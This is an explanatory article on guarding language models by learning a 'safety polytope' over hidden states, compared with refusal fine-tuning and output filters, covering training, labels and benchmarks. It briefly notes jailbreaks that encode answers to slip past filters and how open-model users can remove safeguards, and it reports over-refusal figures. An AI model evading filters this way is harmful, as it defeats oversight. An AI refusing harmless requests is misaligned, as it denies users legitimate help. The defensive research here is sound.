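# Learned safety constraints inside language models, compared with refusal fine-tuning and output filtering

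## Where can a safeguard act on a language model?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly computing which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Some users ask the chatbots, search tools and coding assistants built on these models for things their makers do not want them to provide, such as working malware or instructions for making a weapon. Developers can train the model further so that it declines these requests, which is called refusal fine-tuning. They can also put a separate filter on the text that goes in or comes out. A newer approach acts on the model's internal state, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers use labelled examples to learn a region of internal states that go with safe text, and they correct the model when its state falls outside that region. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025)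 proposed one such method, the safety polytope, and others followed in 2026.

### From request to answer

When a user asks a language model "How do I kill a Python process?", meaning how to stop a running computer program, software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a starting list of numbers for each token and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each list, and a feed-forward block adds the result of processing that list on its own. These additions depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training.

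A token's hidden state, also called its activation or representation, is its running total after a given layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it as the sum of the token's starting numbers and the outputs of all blocks up to and including that layer. A hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B, two small models whose weights anyone can download, and 1,536 in the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The three models that Sadeghi and Becker studied have 32 or 48 layers, so each token has dozens of hidden states.

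Attention mixes in information from earlier words, so the hidden state at the end of a sentence holds information about the whole sentence. For example, "kill a Python process" and "kill a person" end in different states even though they share a verb. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Barrier Steering* that the hidden state of a word in the answer likewise carries information about the user's question and everything written so far. A safeguard that reads this state can therefore use more information than the latest word provides.

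After the last layer the model turns the hidden state into a choice of token. Each token in the vocabulary has a list of numbers of its own. The model multiplies that list with the hidden state, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which x is the text so far, λ(x) the final hidden state and γ(y) the list belonging to a candidate token y:

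$$\Pr(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)\right)$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the only candidate tokens were "Use", with the list (1, 0), and "Sorry", with the list (0, 1). A final hidden state of (2, 1) gives scores of 2 and 1, which the formula turns into probabilities of about 73% and 27%. Changing the hidden state to (1, 2) swaps the probabilities, so the model will probably begin with an apology. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until it produces a marker that ends the answer.

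### Weights, hidden states and text

Refusal fine-tuning acts on the weights. It continues the model's training with examples of refusals to harmful requests, which may slightly change what every layer computes. This requires the weights and the hardware to train them, and for a closed commercial model, usually only the developer has both. A developer who hosts the model can later replace it with a retrained version. Once the weights are public, the developer can't replace the copies that people already have, and anyone with enough computing power can train the refusals out.

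Learned constraints act on a model's hidden states without changing its weights. In Chen and colleagues' procedure, the model runs up to a chosen layer, where a small additional program checks the hidden state. If the state fails, the program replaces it with a nearby one that passes, and the remaining layers then produce the next token as usual. This is a form of steering, which means changing hidden states during generation to change what the model writes. Steering requires access to the model while it runs. The company that serves the model and anyone who runs an open model on their own machine have that access, but a customer who only sends prompts and receives text does not.

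Such a safeguard is fairly easy to change after release. The operator can retrain the small program without changing the model, and in Tran and colleagues' method can also adjust the strength of the correction for each deployment by changing a single number. However, the program works only with the model and layer it was trained for, so a new model needs a new program. Anyone running an open model can also switch the program off.

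Filters act on the text. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, class them as system-level defences, which sit around a model without altering it, as opposed to model-level defences such as refusal training. A filter needs access only to the text, so a firm that builds a product on somebody else's model can add one and replace it quickly. But a filter can check only what the model writes. Mazeika and colleagues cite a warning that a jailbreak, a prompt built to get past a model's safeguards, can make the model write its answer in code, which helps the user evade the filter. For that reason, they recommend combining filters with defences inside the model.

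A safeguard can read in one place and act in another. An activation probe, for example, is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. Some AI companies use probes like filters, to stop an answer rather than rewrite it.

### Concepts as directions

Anyone who draws a boundary around the safe hidden states assumes that safe and unsafe states lie in different places. This assumption usually rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. A feature can be any concept or relation, such as the mood of a film review. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's modern form to a 2022 paper. The idea goes back to a 2013 observation that subtracting the numbers representing "queen" from those representing "king" gives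 roughly the same result as subtracting those for "woman" from those for "man".

Hidden states can be pictured as dots on a sheet of paper. If answers that help with violence land further to the right than other answers, then rightward is the direction for violence, and a dot's distance to the right measures how much of it there is. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an input as lying more or less far along thousands of learned directions at once.

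The simplest classifier on this sheet is a straight line with safe dots on one side. It consists of a direction w and a threshold t, and it accepts a hidden state h when

$$w^{\top}h \le t$$

where the left-hand side again means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. If help with fraud lies upwards while help with violence lies to the right, one line will not do the job well, but several lines can fence off a region. Say a state must have a first number of at most 2, a second number of at most 2, and a sum of at most 3. The state (1, 1) meets all of these conditions, and (2.5, 0) breaks the limit on the first number. The state (1.8, 1.8) stays within both separate limits but its sum is 3.6, so the diagonal line catches it. Each condition is a constraint, and the area that satisfies all of them is the safe set. With thousands of dimensions the lines become flat faces, or facets, and the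 fenced region becomes a polytope, which is where the safety polytope gets its name.

There is encouraging evidence that real models represent safety linearly. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer where safe and unsafe inputs lie furthest apart. A simple linear classifier at that layer could tell them apart in domains from law to computer code and in 16 languages besides English. The best layer tends to be in the middle of the model. Lee and colleagues cite work on a 28-layer model in which reading and steering several concepts, including refusal, worked best at the 15th layer. Nobody has a settled explanation for why middle layers work best, and the mathematical arguments for linear structure cover only the last layer.

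The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample can be counted among the features that aren't. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim is meaningful only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and test data. A line that separates safe from unsafe states in Llama2-7B is not evidence that one exists in another model.

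Directions can also shift during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on hidden states of Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. It worked well when a question stood alone. After a short exchange that announced an "opposite day" and gave a couple of examples, the classifier scored false answers as true, and a direction for ethics flipped in the same way. When the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data, the classifier stayed accurate on general science questions but still flipped on questions about a conversation's own topic, such as whether the model has conscious experiences. The experiments did not cover requests for weapons or malware, but a safe set learned from single questions and answers would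 seem to have the same problem in a long role-play.

### Detecting is not correcting

A classifier only detects whether a hidden state looks unsafe, so the designer must still choose how the system responds. The system can block the answer and show nothing, replace the answer with a refusal, or correct the hidden state and let the model continue.

A comparison by Chen and colleagues shows that the choice matters a great deal. They used their polytope either to reject requests it classed as unsafe or to correct hidden states during generation. On Ministral-8B, correction barely changed the score on a general knowledge exam, from 63.4% to 63.3%. Rejection lowered it to 28.5%, presumably because the polytope classed many harmless exam questions as unsafe. Rejection caused no such drop on Llama2-7B or Qwen2-1.5B. Tran and colleagues kept the detector the same and changed only the correction.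 Using their learned boundary only to trigger a push in one fixed direction stopped far fewer attacks than computing the push afresh for each state.

Detecting unsafe states and shifting them towards safe ones are best treated as separate jobs, because they can call for different directions. For example, safe and unsafe states might form two clouds of points with the same shape, whose centres differ by (1, 1). If the variance within each cloud is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the best linear detector divides each difference by the variance along that axis. This gives weights of (0.25, 1), so the detector relies mostly on the second, less noisy coordinate. Moving from one centre to the other still requires a shift of (1, 1).

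Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best one for steering the model. They built a series of directions from the noise-adjusted detector to the plain difference between centres, and measured how well each one detected and steered, with the disturbance to unrelated text held equal. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that steered best was either the one that detected best or one closer to the plain difference. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so the result applies to harmfulness only by analogy. It is still relevant to any safeguard that bases its correction on a classifier's boundary, because a boundary that detects well may give a correction in the wrong direction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, reach a similar distinction through pure mathematics.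 If all values on an axis are multiplied by ten, a steering vector's entry on that axis must also be multiplied by ten, while a detector's weight must be divided by ten to give the same score. The two are easy to confuse because software stores both as lists of the same length.

### What the benchmarks count

HarmBench is the usual test of resistance to attack. It uses automated attacks to try to draw 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them involving text alone, out of a model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which a classifier finds the behaviour in the answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that under older scoring methods the permitted length of the answer alone could change the ASR by up to 30%, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens. The rate also depends on which attacks are used. An adaptive attack, designed against the particular safeguard in place, is usually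 a harder test than a standard set of attacks.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures the opposite failure, over-refusal, with 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones ("What's the best way to gut a fish?") and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions.

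Two further tests measure whether a model keeps its abilities. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 primary-school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve.

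Researchers also need labelled examples to define what counts as "unsafe". For BeaverTails, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to judge 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs against 14 categories of harm. The annotators judged each pair as a whole, since a sensible answer to a dangerous question can make the pair safe. They agreed on whether a pair was safe about 82% of the time, and a classifier trained on such labels reflects their disagreement. *WildGuard*, by Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), introduces WildGuardMix, a set of 92,000 examples with separate labels for harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals. Rao and colleagues use the question about stopping a Python process to explain why the refusal label is needed. Explaining how to stop the process and refusing to discuss violence are both harmless, so a harm label cannot show which answer is useful.

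Attack success rates have the same blind spot. Suppose three models each face 100 attack prompts and 100 harmless questions:

| Imaginary model | Attacks that drew a harmful answer | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 30 | 2 |
| Selective safeguard | 3 | 6 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 |

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, the best possible score, but Röttger and colleagues call such a model "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". A model that writes gibberish would also score zero, and Chen and colleagues report that under many attacks their corrections could make Ministral-8B's answers incoherent.

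Tran and colleagues measured a result close to the bottom row when they set their correction to its greatest strength on Qwen2-1.5B. The success rate of the standard HarmBench attacks fell from 23.9% to zero, but the model refused 76.9% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 27.6%, and its MMLU score dropped from 55.7% to 37.8%.

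## How can a safe region inside a model be learned from labelled examples?

Nobody can choose the directions and thresholds of a safe set by hand in 4,096 dimensions, so they have to be learned from examples. Xin Chen and Andreas Krause worked on this problem before they turned to language models. Their examples then were trips by simulated cars, and they used mathematics from the theory of decisions under constraints. The safety polytope uses the geometry of that theory but doesn't have its guarantees.

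### Rewards under a budget

A Markov decision process is a standard mathematical model of acting step by step. At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest average total reward.

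A constrained Markov decision process adds costs. Each kind of unwanted behaviour has a cost function c and a budget ξ, and a policy π is safe if its expected total cost stays within every budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\; G(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_j(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c_j(s_t, a_t)\right] \le \xi_j \;\text{ for every } j$$

Here G is the expected total reward, s and a are the state and action at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a driver breaks the speed limit at the first and third steps of every trip, at a cost of 1 each time. The total cost is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, which exceeds a budget of 1.5 however early the driver arrives.

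A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty subtracted from it, but it can't justify exceeding a budget. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which no reward function can replace the budgets. There are one state and two actions, and the budgets allow each action at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to choose by tossing a fair coin. Any reward function that makes this policy optimal must value both actions equally, but then always taking the first action is also optimal, and that exceeds a budget. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, can therefore lead to an unsafe policy even when the observed behaviour is safe.

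Chen and colleagues treat writing as a decision process of this kind. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. The reward represents helpfulness, and the costs represent kinds of harm. But nobody can write down the cost functions, because no formula takes half an answer about chemistry and returns how dangerous it is.

### A safe set from demonstrations alone

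In driving, too, most people can recognise a safe driver, but few could list every rule the driver follows and its exact threshold. Lindner and colleagues developed a method that needs only demonstrations from safe policies, not a list of rules. The drivers can have different destinations and prefer different speeds.

The method describes each policy by its feature averages. A feature is anything measurable about a step, and each average covers many trips, with later steps discounted as before. For example, two features could be minutes per trip above the speed limit and minutes per trip too close to the car in front. Without the discount, driver A averages (2, 6), driver B (6, 2) and driver C (1, 1). All three are safe, but the rule that makes them safe is unknown.

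Now suppose somebody tosses a coin before each trip and drives like A on heads and like B on tails. That person averages (4, 4), halfway between A and B, and must be safe as well. The reason is that Lindner and colleagues assume each cost is a weighted sum of the features. If φ holds the weights and f(π) the feature averages of a policy, then a mixture that follows the first policy a share λ of the time has the cost

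$$\varphi^{\top}\big(\lambda f(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda) f(\pi_2)\big) = \lambda\, \varphi^{\top} f(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)\, \varphi^{\top} f(\pi_2) \le \xi$$

If two numbers are at most ξ, any weighted average of them is also at most ξ. The argument works for any weights and any budget, so it applies even to rules that nobody has stated.

The convex hull of the demonstrations is the set of all points that mixtures of them can reach. Its outline is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. For A, B and C, the hull is a triangle. Each side is a linear constraint of the same form as the facets of a polytope. For example, the side between A and B requires the two features to add up to at most 8. A planner can then use standard software for constrained problems to search for the best policy inside the triangle.

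The hull can exclude safe policies. A policy at (5, 5) lies outside the triangle, but it would be safe if the true limit on the sum were 12 and unsafe if it were 9, and the demonstrations are consistent with both limits. A perfect driver at (0, 0) also lies outside, because the data don't establish that fewer minutes of speeding are better. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the hull can't be enlarged and still be guaranteed to contain only safe policies.

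They tried the method on small grid worlds and on a simulated road junction. At the junction, it learned constraints from cars turning left and right and applied them to a car that had to go straight on. Every policy it found inside the hull was safe, and with about 200 demonstrations the policies also earned high rewards. The versions of inverse reinforcement learning that the researchers adapted for comparison usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when doing so increased the reward. With few demonstrations the hull was small, and the search sometimes found no policy inside it. The car then used a default controller that stood still before the junction. This was safe but earned no reward, much as a chatbot that refuses every request is safe but unhelpful.

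### From average behaviour to single hidden states

Lindner and colleagues name two limitations of their method: all the demonstrations must be safe, and somebody must supply the features. The safety polytope avoids both by learning from unsafe examples as well as safe ones and by taking its features from the language model's hidden states. Like the hull, its safe set is defined by a list of linear constraints that must all hold.

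However, the proof that the safe region has flat sides and no dents applies only to policies, so for hidden states this shape is a modelling assumption. In the driving problem, each point represents a policy's average behaviour over many trips, and a driver can reach the point halfway between two policies by tossing a coin to choose between them. In the safety polytope, each point is the hidden state of one token, and the point halfway between the states of two safe answers does not represent an equal mixture of those answers. The model may never produce that halfway state in normal use, and the theory does not cover how the later layers would process it.

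Budgets also change meaning, because a budget in a constrained decision process limits the total cost over the whole sequence, while a facet constrains each state separately. An answer could in principle stay just inside every facet at each token and still be harmful as a whole. How likely this is depends on how well the hidden state at each token summarises what came before it.

Chen and colleagues also had to give up the hull, because computing one is infeasible in thousands of dimensions. For k demonstrations, the number of operations grows like k log k in two or three dimensions, but like k to the power ⌊d/2⌋ (half of d, rounded down) in d dimensions. With 1,000 demonstrations and ten features, that is on the order of 10<sup>15</sup> operations. Lindner and colleagues discuss a version of the hull that allows for errors in the estimated averages.

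Even with unlimited computing power, the hull would be a poor safe set for hidden states. The hull of 4,000 points in 4,096 dimensions is flat, like a sheet of paper in a room. It has no volume, so practically every new state would fall outside it, including the harmless ones.

A trained classifier avoids this by putting a boundary somewhere between the safe and unsafe examples, but it makes mistakes on both sides of that boundary, whereas everything inside the hull is safe as long as the assumptions hold. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Lindner and colleagues can also divide policies into those that must be safe, those that must be unsafe and those whose safety the demonstrations don't determine. The safety polytope instead classifies every state as safe or unsafe, even a state unlike anything in its training data.

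### Collecting hidden states

Training starts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, such as the question-answer pairs in BeaverTails. The software runs each one through the language model and saves the hidden state of each token at one chosen layer. Chen and colleagues used layer 20 for their HarmBench experiments, somewhat past the middle of each of their three models.

Despite earlier evidence for middle layers, it is not settled which layer is best. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained small polytopes at a range of layers and measured how accurately each sorted BeaverTails examples. On the chat version of Qwen2-1.5B, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers. It also tended to rise on the chat version of the newer Qwen3.5-9B, although that trend could be chance. There was no trend on the base version of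 Qwen3.5-9B, which has not had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Uehara and colleagues suggest that this training moves information about safety towards the end of the model.

The choice of layer changed detection results by only about 3 percentage points, compared with about 8 between models, so a rough choice of layer is enough for detection alone. Correction requires a more careful choice, because no later layers remain to process a change made at the last layer.

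Chen and colleagues then label each token's state in the simplest way, by giving it the label of the whole response. If annotators judged a 200-token answer unsafe, all 200 states count as unsafe examples, including those at an opening "Sure" and the final full stop. This turns a modest set of labelled answers into a very large set of labelled states without further annotation, but many of those labels may be wrong.

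### The concept encoder

The facets do not act on the hidden state directly. A small network, the concept encoder, first turns the hidden state h into a longer list of features z:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b)$$

The matrix W and the list b are learned, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. For example, if the hidden state is (2, −1), b is zero and the three feature directions are (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), then the dot products of the hidden state with those directions are 1, −2 and 1. ReLU replaces the −2 with zero, so the features are (1, 0, 1). The real encoder has 16,384 features. For a model with 4,096-number hidden states, W contains about 67 million weights, which is less than 1% of the size of Ministral-8B.

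During training, a sparsity penalty grows with the sum of each example's features, so most features end up at zero for any given token. This is meant to make each remaining feature respond to something fairly specific. In a raw hidden state, many concepts are encoded in the same numbers, so a facet that excludes one concept tends to exclude others too. The encoder also makes the classifier more flexible, because a facet that is flat in feature space can be bent in the space of hidden states.

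Chen and colleagues tested how much the encoder contributes by removing it. On Ministral-8B, the average attack success rate was 51.5% without the encoder and 1.7% with it, which suggests that flat boundaries in the raw hidden states are not enough for this model. But removing the encoder removes the extra dimensions, the ReLU and the sparsity penalty together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them matters. And since Ministral-8B's corrected answers could become incoherent, some of the gap may come from disrupting the text more heavily, not from identifying unsafe content more accurately.

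Nothing in the sparsity penalty requires the encoder to preserve the rest of the hidden state. It can throw away whatever does not help to separate safe from unsafe examples in the training data. Uehara and colleagues replaced it with a sparse autoencoder, which has a second half that tries to rebuild the hidden state from the features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}} = \lVert \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(h)) - h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{Enc}(h) \rVert_1$$

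The first term measures the error in the rebuilt state, and the second is the sparsity penalty. The sparse autoencoder mainly reduced the number of facets needed. On Qwen2-1.5B, its accuracy averaged 86.8% over the 14 harm categories of BeaverTails, below the 88.4% of the best polytopes that started from random directions. Uehara and colleagues tested classification but ran no attacks, so it is unclear whether the rebuilding term would make a safeguard harder to break.

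### Fitting the facets

Chen and colleagues find the facets by adapting the Convex Polytope Machine, which Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues developed in *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine* for tasks such as detecting malicious web addresses. It learns several linear classifiers at once and encloses one class of examples inside the polytope they form. An example is inside only if it satisfies every facet's constraint, so violating one puts it outside. The two classes are therefore not interchangeable, and the safety polytope encloses the safe states.

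The method is also fast. Kantchelian and colleagues trained it in under five minutes on one processor core to pick out the digit 2 among 8.1 million images. An earlier group had needed two days and 512 processors to train a support vector machine (a standard classifier) with curved boundaries for the same task. Speed matters because 50,000 answers of 100 tokens each already yield five million hidden states.

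Training starts from arbitrary facets and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how badly they fit the examples. Let each facet k have a direction φ and a threshold ξ, so that an example's score on that facet is φᵀz − ξ. A negative score means that the example is on the safe side. In the form that Kantchelian and colleagues use, with the encoder's sparsity penalty added, the loss is

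$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{safe}}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[m + \varphi_k^{\top} z_i - \xi_k\big]_+ \;+ \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unsafe}} \big[m - (\varphi_{k(i)}^{\top} z_i - \xi_{k(i)})\big]_+ \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_i \lVert z_i \rVert_1 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_k \lVert \varphi_k \rVert^2$$

The square brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero. The margin, m, is the minimum distance that examples should be from the boundary.

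The first sum covers the safe examples. A safe example adds nothing to the sum if it lies inside every facet by at least the margin. Otherwise, it adds a penalty for each facet that it crosses or comes within the margin of. The second sum covers the unsafe examples. Each is assigned a single facet, k(i), normally the one on which it scores highest, and adds nothing to the sum if it lies beyond that facet by at least the margin.

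The third term is the sparsity penalty, and the last one keeps the directions short. Without the last term, training could satisfy the margin by scaling up the directions and thresholds, which leaves the boundary where it was. For example, x ≤ 2 and 10x ≤ 20 describe the same boundary, but every score on the second is ten times as large, so an example that barely crosses the boundary could still exceed the margin.

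Suppose there are just two features, x and y, and two facets, x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 3, with a margin of 1. Leaving out the two penalties, some examples cost the following:

| Example (x, y) | Label | Score on x ≤ 2 | Score on y ≤ 3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | safe | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | unsafe | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| (2.5, 1) | unsafe | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| (1.8, 2.5) | safe | −0.2 | −0.5 | 1.3 |

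The unsafe example at (2.5, 1) is on the correct side of the boundary but only 0.5 beyond it. This is 0.5 short of the required margin, so its penalty is 0.5. The safe example at (1.8, 2.5) is also on the correct side, but it gets a penalty of 0.8 for being too close to the first facet and 0.5 for being too close to the second.

Training adjusts the facets slightly after each example to reduce the loss. For the unsafe example at (2.5, 1), it adds a small multiple of the example to the assigned facet's direction and lowers the threshold. With a multiple of 0.1, the direction changes from (1, 0) to (1.25, 0.1) and the threshold from 2 to 1.9. The example's score rises from 0.5 to about 1.3, so its loss falls to zero. But the safe example at (1, 1) now scores −0.55 on the same facet, which is too close to zero, so its loss rises from 0 to 0.45. The next update on that example will move the facet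 part of the way back. After many such updates, the facets settle where the opposing changes roughly balance.

Training can get stuck with the facets in a poor arrangement, because which facet handles which unsafe example changes as the facets move. If those assignments were fixed in advance, the task would split into separate problems, one per facet, each with a single best solution that standard methods can find. Kantchelian and colleagues found that a few facets tended to take nearly all the examples outside the polytope while the rest did nothing. *Learning convex polytopes with margin* (Gottlieb, Kaufman and colleagues, 2018) gives an efficient algorithm for data that some polytope separates with a margin, which suggests that the general task is feasible. However, the safety polytope does not use that algorithm, and real hidden states may not be separable.

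Kantchelian and colleagues' remedy is a rule based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the examples are spread. If p is the share of unsafe examples that go to facet k, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The entropy is zero when all examples are assigned to one facet and highest when they are spread equally across all facets. For example, suppose the first facet has seven examples and the second has one, which gives an entropy of about 0.54, and the designer has set a minimum of 0.8. A new unsafe example scores highest on the first facet. Assigning it there would lower the entropy to 0.50, so the rule assigns it to the second facet instead, which raises the entropy to 0.76. The second facet then shifts towards detecting that example and others like it.

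The rule reduced errors on all four tasks that Kantchelian and colleagues tried. Errors in sorting news articles fell from 3.69% to 2.82%, while errors in spotting malicious web addresses barely changed, from 1.35% to 1.32%. In a safeguard, spreading the examples across facets may also help a person work out which kind of harm each facet responds to, if different facets catch different groups of unsafe states.

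### How reliable are the labels?

The loss treats every label as correct, so the polytope can only be as good as its labels. Labelling answers works better than labelling prompts. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares the two on 1,050 pairs of prompts and answers. Labels based on the prompt alone matched the verdicts on the whole pair only 57% to 63% of the time, depending on who gave the verdict. Models often answer malicious prompts harmlessly. In the full dataset, 53% of prompts were labelled malicious, but Google's Gemma models, the family with the highest rate of harmful answers, gave them only 5.55% of the time on average. A polytope trained on prompt labels would learn to recognise dangerous topics and would count a polite refusal of a malicious prompt as unsafe.

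Labels for whole answers are still noisy. Two people and an AI judge all agreed on 90.29% of those 1,050 pairs, which is higher than the 82% for BeaverTails. But most of the answers were harmless, and annotators who nearly always choose "safe" will often agree by chance.

One way to clean up the labels is to keep only the clear cases. *ForeSight* (2026), which also trains a detector on hidden states, uses three other language models to judge each finished answer and discards the answer unless all three agree. On one set of 550 harmful requests, this removed 22% of Llama3.1-8B's answers. On the same requests, at least one judge labelled 92 of Qwen3-8B's answers harmful, but all three labelled only nine harmful. Strict filtering can therefore leave very few unsafe examples from a model that rarely gives harmful answers. It also removes the borderline cases, which would show where the boundary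 should be.

Some of the disagreement is about policy, so more careful annotation won't remove it. Qwen3Guard, a family of language models that Alibaba's Qwen team trained to judge prompts and answers, has a third label, "controversial", for content that one service might allow and another might not. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results with controversial content counted either as unsafe (the strict reading) or as safe (the loose reading). The results are F1 scores, which combine missed harms and false alarms into one number out of 100. On one set of prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 91.4 with the strict reading and 76.0 with the loose one. On another set, the loose reading scored higher, at 81.3 compared with 68.8. Polytopes trained on these two sets would have learned different safe regions.

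Copying the response label to every token can give nearly identical points opposite labels. Two answers may both begin with "Sure, here is", one leading to a cake recipe and the other to a bomb recipe, and their hidden states at "Sure" may be nearly the same. If both points are at (1, 1) in the worked example and the threshold on x is a number ξ between 0 and 2, the safe copy has a loss of 2 − ξ and the unsafe copy has a loss of ξ, so the total is 2 wherever the facet is placed. With nine safe copies and one unsafe copy, the total is 18 − 8ξ, which is lowest at ξ = 2, so the point stays inside the safe set. With nine unsafe copies and one safe copy, the total is lowest at ξ = 0, so the point falls outside the safe set.

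The mix of safe and harmful examples in the training data determines how ambiguous states are classified. The Qwen team found a similar effect in its own text classifier. Doubling the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from an even split led the classifier to label some borderline test cases safe that it had previously labelled unsafe. Similarly, if a polytope's training data contain many long harmful answers, the ordinary words in those answers could push its facets inwards, and the safeguard would then interfere with harmless text.

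Some early tokens in a harmful answer are still correctly labelled "unsafe". The hidden state at "Sure" also contains information about the request. If that is enough to predict that a bomb recipe will follow, "unsafe" is a useful label, because a safeguard should act before the recipe appears. The copied label is therefore best understood as a forecast, more accurate at some tokens than at others. *ForeSight* relies on this by recording hidden states while the model writes and labelling them by how the answer turns out. It also uses answers that the monitored model wrote itself, whereas with ready-made pairs like those in BeaverTails, the model only reads another writer's text.

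Other researchers have tried to label tokens individually. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) compares three ways of doing this for a monitor that stops harmful answers midway. One marks the tokens to which a safety-trained model assigns a much lower probability than an uncensored version of the same model does. Another asks GPT-4o-mini to make the answer harmless only by deleting words, and marks the deleted words. The third method is the crudest but worked best. It applies the response's label only to content words, such as nouns and verbs, and not to words like "the" and "of".

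The Qwen team used a labelling method that needs more computation for the version of Qwen3Guard that checks text as it appears. They cut unsafe answers off at different points, had language models continue them several times, and checked how often the continuations were unsafe. A language model also judged each partial answer. Together these tests locate the token at which the answer becomes unsafe, and every token before it is labelled safe. Chen and colleagues could use such labels without changing their loss, but a polytope trained on them would learn to recognise harm once it has begun, and would lose some of the early warning that the copied labels provide.

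## What shape is the boundary between safe and unsafe, and how many constraints does it take?

Training sets the position of each facet, but the designer must choose the polytope's number of facets beforehand. With too few, some kinds of harm may get through, but each extra facet adds a condition that harmless text can fail. The designer also has to choose between flat and curved facets.

### Varying the number of facets

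Chen and colleagues trained polytopes with 1 to 50 facets and ran seven HarmBench attacks against each. On Llama2-7B, the average attack success rate fell below 0.1% with 20 facets and stayed low. Ministral-8B and Qwen2-1.5B kept improving up to about 30 facets, after which their results fluctuated slightly.

The classification experiments used up to 60 facets and measured accuracy on each of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails. Average accuracy rose until about 30 to 40 facets and then levelled off, but the effect varied widely by category. On Ministral-8B, accuracy on political topics fell from 86.9% with one facet to 57% with 30, while accuracy on misinformation rose from 56% with one facet to 75.5% with ten. Some results varied by 10 to 20 points between training runs, so the best result for any one category may be partly luck.

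A single facet detects unsafe content almost as accurately as the full polytope. With all categories pooled, one facet classified 80.2% of examples correctly on Ministral-8B, compared with 82.2% for the full polytope, and the gap was smaller on the other two models. The concept encoder probably helps, because it lets even a single facet form a curved boundary in the space of hidden states. Extra facets seem to help more with defence than with detection, possibly because correcting a hidden state also requires a direction to move it in, and each facet supplies a different one.

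Chen and colleagues also noticed that many facets stay inactive, meaning that the training examples rarely cross them. They suspect the loss, which may not make full use of the available facets. The entropy rule is supposed to spread unsafe examples across facets, but they set its minimum at only half of the highest possible entropy. For K facets the highest value is log₂ K, when all of them take an equal share, and half of that equals the entropy of an equal split among √K facets:

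$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 K = \log_2 \sqrt{K}$$

With 49 facets, for example, seven facets that share all the unsafe examples equally satisfy the rule, even if the other 42 do nothing. A polytope with 30 facets may therefore have far fewer than 30 working constraints.

### Do facets specialise in kinds of harm?

The training labels distinguish only safe from unsafe. If different facets still respond to different kinds of harm, an operator could learn something about why a state failed from which facet it violates. Chen and colleagues looked for this specialisation in two ways.

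They first computed the mutual information between each facet's scores and each BeaverTails category, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If half of the examples involve violence, the mutual information is 1 bit when a facet's score always reveals which half, and zero when the score is no help. In a 50-facet polytope without the encoder, one facet had mutual information above 0.93 with eight categories. With the encoder, facets more often had a high value for only one category.

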